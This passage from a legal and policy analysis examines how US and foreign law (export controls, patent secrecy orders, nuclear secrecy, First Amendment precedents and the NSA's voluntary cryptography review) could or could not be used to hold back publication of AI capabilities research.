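A similar letter about an unpublished training method would avoid the argument over remote access, since explaining a method to a foreign colleague does transfer technology. The letter could stop a company from sharing the method with foreign employees. It is less clear whether it could stop a paper, because the company might already have sent the manuscript to a conference, which counts as publication under section 734.7. The company might well comply anyway, as Anthropic did. A university researcher who had always meant to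 publish would have a much better defence.

Commerce might instead rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions. But the act's Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials", which clearly include scientific papers. The 2018 export law has no such limit.

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed a less restrictive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on their abilities in cyberattack and defence. Under the order, nothing in the section on this access authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance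 for the development, publication or release of AI models.

That sentence protects developers less than it appears to, because it limits only what agencies may do under that section, and a later clause preserves any powers they have under other laws. So Lutnick's letter went against the spirit of the order but didn't violate it. Two weeks after the letter, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and waited until July for approval of a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of export controls has made the framework voluntary in name only.

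According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration finalised the framework in August but had still not published it by mid-October. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. For authors, the main gap is that the framework covers only finished models.

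If officials wanted only to see results, they could try the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry, though that power does not extend to blocking publication. President Biden's 2023 order on AI invoked the Act to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

### The Dutch licence for an influenza paper

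The Dutch government has used export law to hold back a scientific manuscript. In 2011 Ron Fouchier and colleagues at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The work had already caused an international dispute over its safety, and they wanted to publish it in the American journal *Science*. The government told Fouchier that sending the paper to the United States was an export of controlled technology and required a licence. Sending it without one could have meant up to six years in prison.

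Fouchier applied for the licence under protest. The government granted it in late April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus MC went to court anyway, because it did not want future papers to need permission.

The rule came from the European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 428/2009, which listed H5N1 and the technology for developing or producing it. Two exemptions seemed to help Fouchier, one for information already in the public domain and one for basic scientific research. The regulation defined basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not directed primarily at a practical aim.

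In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on both exemptions. Fouchier's techniques were known, but he had combined them in new steps, so the paper contained information that was not yet public. Finding out which mutations let the virus spread through the air also had a practical purpose, such as helping health authorities watch for dangerous strains. The court thought the exemptions should be narrow because the regulation was meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

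In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set that ruling aside without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence. Erasmus MC had received its licence and published, so the court found that the medical centre no longer had a legal interest in the case. The 2013 judgment is therefore not a binding precedent, and no higher court has settled the question.

Most of the difference from the American position comes from the wording of the exemptions. An American author is exempt if they intend to publish, whereas the European rule requires the information to be public already. The Haarlem court's reading of "basic" would make it hard for AI researchers to claim the exemption for basic research, since a paper on cheaper training has an obvious practical aim. But the Dutch government could act only because H5N1 was on the list, which does not include general training methods. To repeat the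 Dutch approach for AI, a country would first have to define the dangerous methods in a list, which the MIRI drafters found difficult.

The case is also weak evidence that licensing would slow publication. Fouchier got his licence within days, and the dispute about safety caused the paper's long delay.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government bar inventors from disclosing their inventions, even if they have never taken public money or agreed to secrecy. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Violating the order can bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary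 of Commerce and claim compensation.

The government uses this power often, and 6,057 secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022. Many cover inventions that the government owned or paid for, so far fewer private inventors are under one.

Two secrecy orders on academic cryptographers show how awkwardly the system fits open science. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device he had tried to patent. His chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. In January 1987 Adi Shamir, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige of the Weizmann Institute in Israel received one covering a method of proving one's identity without revealing the secret used to prove it. They had applied for an American patent six months earlier and had since presented the work at conferences. The order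 required the three Israelis to keep secret something that cryptographers in several countries had already heard. The government soon rescinded it, reportedly with help from the NSA.

The main weakness of secrecy orders for AI papers is that they apply only after somebody files for a patent. The contestants who developed Muon simply posted their code. Even an author who wants a patent can publish first, since US law allows a year after publication to apply. If the government often imposed secrecy orders on AI methods, researchers would probably start posting preprints before applying for patents.

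### Nuclear secrecy and ordinary classification

US nuclear law is broader than patent law because it applies even if no one has filed an application. The Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. This "born secret" rule would apply even to a physicist who worked out a weapon design alone at home.

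Anyone who discloses restricted data with reason to believe it will injure the United States can go to prison for up to ten years, or for life if they intended the injury. The government can also ask a court to stop a publication, as it did against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979. The Act does not make ordinary authors submit manuscripts, but it does require anyone who makes an invention useful in atomic weapons or in producing nuclear material to report it to the government within 180 days, unless they apply for a patent. This duty is probably the closest thing in US law to the MIRI draft's secure reporting system for accidental discoveries.

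A paper on training language models is not nuclear data, so Congress would have to pass an equivalent law for AI, as Mark and Scher discuss. The nuclear definition works tolerably well because it is limited to data about a few weapons and materials. A law that made every method for training more capable models secret from the moment it was devised would cover a large part of computer science, and many people would commit a crime without knowing it.

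Ordinary classification does not cover a method that a company or a student developed independently. The government can therefore use classification, the tool NSDD-189 prefers, to control research done under a government contract, but not most of the work at frontier laboratories.

### Grants, contracts and clearances

The government has more freedom to require review of research it funds. An agency could fund AI research on the condition that researchers submit their papers for review before publication, and researchers who object could decline the money. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the 2026 biology policy already bases funding on the content of research, and it restricts certain international research as well as gain-of-function work.

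Most of the recent conditions on AI-relevant funding restrict whom researchers can work with. AIP (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation plans to bar the use of its grants for work with foreign organisations that US agencies consider security risks, including many Chinese companies and some Chinese universities. AAU, an association of research universities, describes a similar ban on Defense Department money for universities that do fundamental research with listed entities. An agency could check compliance with such rules by comparing partners' names with a list, but it would need someone to read the papers to enforce a condition about capabilities research.

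The Defense Department already has a contract clause that works as prepublication review. Contractors may not release even unclassified information about their project without the contracting officer's approval, which they must request at least ten business days before release. Fundamental research is exempt if the officer agrees in writing that the project qualifies. An agency could copy this clause into AI contracts now, though applying it to unclassified fundamental research would be hard to reconcile with NSDD-189.

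Funding conditions would mostly reach universities, where a typical paper matters less to frontier progress. Companies finance most of their own research, and an agency has no grant to withdraw from a contest open to anyone with a rented computer.

A contract can bind a person for much longer than a grant can. Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency in 1968 and signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American withdrawal from Vietnam, without submitting it for review. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), without hearing oral argument, although the government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. The Court held that he had breached a relationship of trust, made him hand over his earnings from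 the book, and left in place an order requiring him to submit future writings for review.

*Snepp* shows that a reviewer can have real power over someone who signed a prepublication review agreement. AI company employees who receive access to sensitive intelligence already take on such duties, and the clearances that the NSA was considering in December 2026 could extend them to more cryptographers. Some staff at frontier AI companies might agree to submit papers in return for classified threat information or government contracts. Their employers rarely let them publish important methods anyway, so the agreement would matter most after they left. An academic who refused to sign would have no such duty to the government.

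### Rules in Europe, Britain and China

In 2021, the EU replaced the regulation applied in Fouchier's case with Regulation 2021/821, which kept the exemptions for public information and basic research. The new regulation also lets a member state, for reasons of public security, control items that are not on the common list, so one government could add AI methods by itself. The EU's AI Act offers no alternative route because it exempts AI systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and does not generally cover research and development before a product reaches the market.

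British export law has similar exemptions and an extra safeguard. Under section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not restrict communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, or making information generally available, unless the restriction is necessary and no broader than it needs to be. A minister could perhaps meet that test for a working attack on bank encryption. The test would be much harder to meet for a training method whose danger depends on what someone else does with it years later. The UK can also impose secrecy on patent applications.

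China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The catalogue mainly concerns transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, and DeepSeek's open publications suggest that the authorities do not treat an ordinary AI paper as such a transfer. Many Chinese universities do check papers for state secrets before submission. China has more of the rules and procedures needed for prepublication review than the United States, but it does not appear to use them to slow AI.

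### Who each US instrument reaches

| Instrument | University author | Company author | Independent author |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR as they stand | No, if the author intends to publish | Mainly methods the company keeps unpublished | No, if the author intends to publish |
| EAR with a new exception and list entry for AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ITAR | Military technical data, with an exemption for fundamental research | Military technical data | Military technical data |
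| "Is informed" letter | Weak against work meant for publication | Strong until the company publishes | Weak, and officials must first know of the work |
| Voluntary framework of 2026 | No | Finished models only | No |
| Defense Production Act | Reports at most | Reports, but no power to stop a paper | Reports at most |
| Secrecy order | Only after a patent application | Only after a patent application | Only after a patent application |
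| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear information only | Nuclear information only | Nuclear information only |
| Ordinary classification | Work done for the government | Work done for the government | Almost never |
| Grant condition | Yes, for funded work | Seldom | Seldom |
| Contract or clearance | Those who sign | Those who sign | Those who sign |

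## Whether US courts would allow it

US courts might let an agency briefly hold back a few papers whose publication would cause prompt and serious harm, but they would probably not let it hold back an ordinary paper on cheaper training. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and judges apply it to scientific writing as well as political speech. People who sign secrecy agreements, as Frank Snepp did, give up much of that protection, but most AI researchers have not signed such agreements.

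### Why judges distrust bans before publication

Suppose Congress made it a crime to publish a training method that endangers national security. The university researcher with the cost-halving method could still publish. To punish her, the government would have to charge her, convince a jury and defend the law on appeal, and in the meantime anyone could read the paper and judge how dangerous it was. Under compulsory review, an official could stop the paper without proving anything to a court, and outsiders could not check the decision because they could not read it. If a judge then ordered her not to publish and she disobeyed, she could usually go to prison even if a higher court later found the order unconstitutional.

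The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances, and officials had used it against a Minneapolis weekly that had accused them of tolerating gangsters. The Court struck down the law by five votes to four, but said the government could still stop a few kinds of publication in advance, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

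Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers six to three, about two weeks after the first restraining order. Its joint opinion of a few paragraphs found that the government had not justified the restraint. The best-known test comes from a separate opinion by Justice Stewart, which only Justice White joined. Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher attribute those words to the whole Court, which overstates their authority a little, but later judges have used them as the standard, including in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

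The government must prove that the harm is close to certain, would come soon, would be irreversible, and would result from the publication itself rather than from a long chain of other people's choices.

A ban on publication and a punishment afterwards differ less than they may seem to, since the threat of a ten-year sentence will also keep most people from publishing. Justice White, who voted for the newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case, suggested that the government might still be able to prosecute them after publication. A narrow criminal law against publishing dangerous papers might therefore survive a court challenge more easily than compulsory review. But the law would still have to define which papers are dangerous, and a prosecution can't undo the spread of a method that people have already downloaded.

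### The hydrogen-bomb article

*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is the closest American precedent for stopping private citizens from publishing technical information. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish his article to show how little nuclear secrecy achieved.

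The editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the article contained restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and in March the government sued. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order and then, on 26 March, an injunction barring the magazine from publishing the disputed technical passages.

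Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a hydrogen bomb takes the resources of a state, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He compared the information to troop movements in wartime, the exception in *Near*. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while a mistake in its favor might lead to nuclear war. He said he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act.

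The magazine appealed. On 16 September, before the appeals court had ruled, a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government abandoned its case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue. The restraint had lasted about six months.

Because the case became moot, no higher court decided whether Warren was right, or whether Congress may make information secret from the moment a private person thinks of it. His ruling does not bind other judges. For supporters of AI review, the most encouraging thing about it is that a judge who believes the stakes are high enough may accept less than near-certainty of harm. The case also shows that an injunction works poorly against information that several people can piece together for themselves.

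By suing, the government also publicly confirmed that Morland had got the bomb roughly right. Mark and Scher note a similar problem with prosecuting leaks, where a trial can reveal more secrets than the leak did. The problem would be worse for AI methods, because most new optimizers turn out not to work well, and a public injunction against one would be strong evidence that it does.

### Encryption code in court

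In the 1990s, courts had to decide whether the government could require a licence to publish computer code. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. It used a one-way hash function, which turns a message into a short code that can't feasibly be reversed. The State Department controlled the export of encryption but not of hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, and designed Snuffle partly to show how easily a hash function could be turned into a cipher. Some later accounts, including Mark and Scher's, wrongly describe Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws.

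Bernstein had written a mathematical paper, source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and instructions in English explaining the code. He asked whether he needed a licence to publish them, and the State Department replied that he needed one for all three. According to EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, the rules also required him to register as an arms dealer. He sued in February 1995. In June the department conceded that the rules did not cover the paper but still insisted on a licence for the code and the instructions.

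A district judge ruled for Bernstein, and President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote its own licensing rules. Under these rules, anybody could publish encryption code in a printed book without a licence, but needed one to export the same code on a floppy disk or post it on an open website. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. The applicant could not ask a court to review the final decision.

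In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because a computer can act on it. Fletcher answered that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that it keeps some protection even though it can also control a computer. Otherwise, she reasoned, the government could censor spoken words as soon as computers began to obey spoken commands. She found that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, and she cited evidence that some cryptographers had already begun censoring themselves to avoid trouble with future license applications. The dissenting judge regarded the export of source code as conduct, and thought people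 used code to express ideas too rarely to let Bernstein challenge the whole licensing scheme.

People often cite this opinion as establishing that code is speech, but it is no longer law. The appeals court withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government then relaxed the rules, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back without a new ruling. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the district judge ruled against him in July 2003 for lack of standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle him to sue.

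*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing code but might need a licence to export an electronic copy. The federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also told courts to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. That approach is more favourable to regulators than Fletcher's. The court sent the case back to the district court because the rules had changed.

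The government changed its rules before either case produced a final decision on the old licensing scheme. Since 2000, people who publish encryption source code have mostly had to notify the government rather than wait for its permission. Even at its strictest, the old scheme did not cover printed papers for long, so a review board for AI papers would need broader power than the government was willing to defend in 1995.

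### The procedure a review board would need

Some licensing schemes for speech are lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve every film before a cinema could show it. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it, although Maryland admitted that the board would have passed it. The Court overturned his conviction because a cinema owner who disagreed with the board had to start the court case himself, and might wait months for an answer. A censor could act lawfully only if:

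- it decided within a short, fixed time
- a court reviewed its decision promptly
- the censor itself had to go to court and prove that it could suppress the film

Mark and Scher add that the law must give clear standards for refusing permission. They note that a content-neutral permit system, such as one for gatherings in a park, does not need all of these safeguards. That exception would hardly help an AI review board, which would read papers to find certain content.

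The Court has not set one deadline for every scheme. In a 1971 case about photographs seized by customs officers, it gave the government 14 days to go to court and said the court should finish the case within 60 days of the filing. If Congress borrowed those figures, a lawful hold on the university researcher's paper might work as follows.

1. She submits the paper, and the board has 14 days to compare it with a standard written into the law.
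2. If the board does nothing, she publishes on the fifteenth day.
3. If the board objects, its lawyers must file a case by the fourteenth day and bring evidence that publication would cause the harm the law describes.
4. A judge rules within another 60 days. Until then she waits, and if the board loses, she publishes.

The board could hold a paper for at most 74 days without convincing a judge. A government embargo of six months, like the one Google DeepMind places on strategic papers, would almost certainly be struck down, although a company may impose one on its own staff. The encryption rules failed on every count. Their standard was consistency with national security and foreign policy, which the Ninth Circuit panel called little better than no constraint. A law requiring the board to block papers that "dramatically" reduce computing needs, to use the MIRI draft's term, might meet a similar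 objection.

Some evidence suggests that such safeguards can keep courts from striking down a secrecy rule. The FBI can order a phone or internet company to hand over customer records and tell nobody. After courts criticised these gag orders, Congress let recipients demand that the government go to court within 30 days to defend the order, and in 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld the revised system. But these companies knew the secret only because the government had approached them, whereas an AI researcher develops her method herself.

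A board that met every deadline would also have to prove serious harm in court. The Maryland censors were looking for obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect, so a judge could decide whether a film was obscene. No comparable category of unprotected research exists.

### Papers, code and weights

Mark and Scher distinguish between the algorithms used to train and run a model and the weights that training produces. Courts would probably protect the algorithms, because engineers write them in readable code, discuss them and teach them to students, whereas nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. They compare this to the plans for a skyscraper, where the building's look expresses something but the lift shafts and fire exits only have to work. They admit that a critic could call expression and function inseparable in a language model, whose function is to produce language.

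They also liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. But a footnote in Fletcher (1999), in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice et al*, expressly left open whether object code is protected, because Snuffle did not involve any. They may still be right about weights, but they are arguing by analogy rather than from a ruling.

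The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, agrees with them about weights, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give a machine instructions. An essay published by Lawfare, a website on national security law, takes nearly the opposite view. It calls language models a form of "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, and argues that courts should apply their strictest test to laws about them. Rozenshtein's reading seems closer to the encryption cases, which depended on how programmers use code to communicate. But published weights do at least let other researchers study a model, and no court has had to decide the question.

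Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech and advises lawmakers to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights regardless. This is sensible advice, because courts could strike down a system without such protections if they later decide that weights are speech. If they decide otherwise, the agency will have accepted some deadlines it did not need.

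A researcher may release a capabilities paper, its training code and the model's weights on the same day. Courts would be most likely to let the government block the weights, less likely to let it block the code, and least likely to let it block the paper. But someone with enough chips can use the paper to train a stronger model than the one released, so restricting weights alone would do little to slow progress.

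### Two kinds of restraint, and the need for Congress

Mark and Scher distinguish "classic" prior restraints, which ban publication outright, from "administrative" ones, which are licensing systems that usually grant permission. They expect courts to accept a licensing requirement for releasing AI models if it has proper safeguards, but they think classifying research would be a classic restraint and would have to meet Stewart's test. A review board for papers would fall between the two. Reviewing manuscripts would resemble licensing, but whenever the board permanently blocked one, it would have to justify a ban.

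In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two groups on the government's terrorist list, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher, writing about model licences, conclude from the case that courts may accept a future risk as grounds for a restriction. The case supports licensing models more than reviewing papers, because the Court stressed that the law did not cover people who spoke independently of the groups, and a researcher who posts a paper publicly is speaking independently.

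They also suggest that company research might get less protection than academic research, but this is doubtful. Courts give less protection to commercial speech, which mostly means advertising, and a technical paper is not an advertisement just because its author works for Google.

Even a restraint that satisfied the First Amendment would need a legal basis. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could classify AI research or restrict model releases generally, and that Congress would have to pass a law. This casts doubt on the quickest route, in which Commerce would remove AI papers from its exclusion for published work. The 2018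 export law also exempts most of Commerce's decisions from ordinary court review, so a licence for papers under that law would have one of the faults that the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules.

A new agency would then have to write its rules. Mark and Scher write that White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days, and review of the final version another 90. That is seven or eight months, not counting the drafting or the replies to comments. If methods improve sixfold a year, the computing power needed for a given result would fall by about two-thirds in that time, and any numerical threshold in the draft would be out of date. Congress could shorten the process by exempting the agency from some of these steps, and rules about military or foreign affairs can already skip public comment.

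### The test applied to three papers

The table applies Stewart's test to the university researcher's method, to a working attack on a cipher that banks still use, and to a method whose authors say it lets an AI system improve itself without human help. The answers are predictions, since no court has ruled on a similar case.

| Paper | Is harm nearly certain? | Is it direct? | Is it immediate? | Is it irreparable? | Could a ban survive? |
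|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method that halves training cost | No | No | No | Hard to say | Almost certainly not |
| Working attack on a cipher in use | Yes, if it is cheap to run | Yes | Yes, until users switch | Largely | Possibly, for a short time |
| Method for AI self-improvement | Unknown | Partly | Depends on the chips needed | Possibly | Unlikely without a demonstration |

The cipher attack is the government's strongest case. A criminal could use it on the day of publication, and nobody can make stolen messages secret again. The government could also say when the danger would pass, because banks can replace the cipher. A judge could then order the authors to withhold the working details for, say, four months, while letting them announce that the cipher is weak. The case would be much weaker if the attack needed a year on a large cluster, or if most users had already switched ciphers.

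Even here the government might lose. In August 2008 the Boston transit authority got a federal judge to stop three MIT students from giving a conference talk about flaws in the subway's fare cards. The conference had already handed out their slides. Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order. He based his ruling on the wording of a computer-crime law, not on the First Amendment, so the case mainly shows that courts issue such orders quickly, but often too late to keep the information from getting out.

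The self-improvement paper is the hardest case. A supporter of review could borrow Warren's reasoning and argue that a judge should not wait for certainty when a mistake could be catastrophic. But Warren's 1979 case concerned the hydrogen bomb, whose destructive power was already known. Mark and Scher point out that AI has not demonstrated comparable destructive power, and might not before a court has to rule. They find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

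The government could improve its chances by first testing the method in a secure laboratory. A judge might be persuaded if officials had watched a system build several better successors in a week. The researchers' own claims would persuade few judges, since researchers have a strong incentive to exaggerate. If the method needed thousands of advanced chips, the researchers' lawyers would also ask why the government could not monitor the few organisations that own that many. That would be a strong argument, because courts expect the government to try measures that don't restrict speech before it bans any speech.

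Papers on ordinary efficiency methods would be the hardest to restrain, even though they are the main subject of any review meant to slow AI. Suppose that 100 equally useful papers together improve training efficiency sixfold in a year. Each paper contributes an improvement of about 1.8 per cent, or less than four days' worth of progress. Their combined effect may be dangerous, but a judge would be considering one paper by one author, and the government would have to prove that this paper would surely cause a disaster. Its lawyers could not name the model that would do the harm, the company that would train it, or when the harm would happen. They would also have to explain why a frontier laboratory could keep using the same method in private.

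Other areas of law deal with small contributions to a large harm by setting general limits. A factory must obey a pollution rule even if it can show that its own smoke never made anyone ill, and judges accept this because smoke is not speech. A government worried about the combined effect of many small advances would therefore have a stronger legal case if it limited chips or large training runs, because it would not have to prove that each one was dangerous.

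## Running the review: volume, staff and deadlines

Even if a law survived in court, the government would need people to read the papers. The NSA seems to be the only state body that has reviewed computing papers over many years. From the early 1980s it asked cryptographers to send in their manuscripts, but it could not compel them to do so or to make the changes it requested.

### The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers

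In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warning that it and its authors might be breaking arms export law by publishing articles on encryption. The IEEE was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University, where Martin Hellman of Stanford and two of his students were to present new work. Reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but warned Hellman that he could go to jail if a court disagreed. Hellman presented the students' papers himself because Stanford could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government took no action.

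Hellman had earlier tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which subjects he should leave alone, but its staff would not tell him. An AI agency would face the same problem if it kept its list of worrying methods secret, because authors cannot avoid topics they haven't been told about.

Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work. He sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but an internal NSA history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", so he turned to persuasion. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982)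 reports that the group considered and rejected compulsory review. Its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed, and they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

In 1981 the group recommended a trial that would work as follows.

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and announces which research areas it wants to see.
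2. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returns it promptly and explains, as far as it can, any changes, cuts or delay it would like.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director chooses two members and the President's science adviser chooses three.
5. The author and the journal decide whether to comply.

George Davida, whose own cipher device had been under a secrecy order in 1978, was the only member to dissent. In a minority report, he opposed all restraints. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to argue for government controls. Congress never made review compulsory. In the 1990s, however, the State Department maintained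 that Daniel Bernstein needed a licence even for his mathematical paper, and it dropped that position only after he sued.

The NSA objected to few papers. By 1982 it had handled about 46 and raised concerns about two. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a report by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, puts the total at about 200 by 1984. The NSA challenged nine of those, and the authors changed six and withdrew three. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) cites an NSA spokeswoman as saying the agency approved about 93 per cent of papers. By comparison, the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a single optics meeting in 1982.

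The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. Davida disagreed and told Markoff that the NSA had "bullied the academic community". The count of challenged papers cannot settle this because it leaves out any work people avoided or never submitted.

These figures also don't show how many important papers the NSA let through. Earlier, when the agency reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, it approved one from Ron Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, the cipher that came to protect most encrypted internet traffic. The reviewers were experts in cryptography, but according to the internal history, Rivest had worded the proposal so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat".

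The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would get into print while the agency was still reading it. In the 1980s this risk was tolerable because journals took months to publish, which gave the NSA time to read a manuscript without delaying anyone. An AI researcher can post a preprint the evening it is finished, so a review that ran alongside publication would usually finish too late, and one that came first would always add delay. Talks are also a problem. Hellman remarked that researchers kept from publishing would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication".

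The NSA also had no remedy when somebody ignored its wishes. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from the Cornell symposium, was working at Xerox and had written a paper on fast software encryption. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish, while the NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. A colleague whom Merkle had asked for comments gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network.

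Accounts differ on when the scheme ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people used it for a decade, until it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996. Both may be right, if the NSA never cancelled the scheme and authors gradually stopped using it. By then, Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, the government had realised that it could not control research but could slow the spread of strong encryption by restricting exports of products, and it relied on that instead.

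Cryptography was also an unusually easy field to review. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was reading one or two papers a week.

### Four pathogen projects

The US health department's 2017 framework for enhanced-pathogen research, known as P3CO, had an even smaller caseload. Its panel reviewed four projects in about seven years. ASPR lists the outcomes of those reviews.

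| Referred | Panel's decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (two influenza projects) | Acceptable with changes to raise benefits and lower risks | Funding released in 2019 |
| 2019 | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | The rest of the project went ahead |
| 2024 | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | No part received funding |

The two influenza projects had first passed scientific review in 2013, and a government pause stopped the risky parts in October 2014. The researchers waited more than four years for permission, though most of that time passed before the panel existed. The panel had only four cases, so its workload is unlikely to explain any delay.

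Critics complained that the department never said publicly who took part in the reviews, although NIH publishes the names of its grant reviewers. They also wanted to see how officials had weighed the risks against the benefits. The department does not release proposals it declined to fund, so outsiders cannot check the refusals. An agency reviewing AI research would have a stronger excuse for secrecy, since publishing its reasons for blocking a training method could reveal the method.

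GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the framework did not fully meet five requirements for effective oversight: the ability to carry out reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence from the people under review, and the authority to enforce decisions. To improve independence, the 2026 biology policy places its new review body in a federally funded research centre, an outside organisation that works mainly for the government. An AI agency could copy this arrangement but would need far more staff.

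### How many papers would arrive

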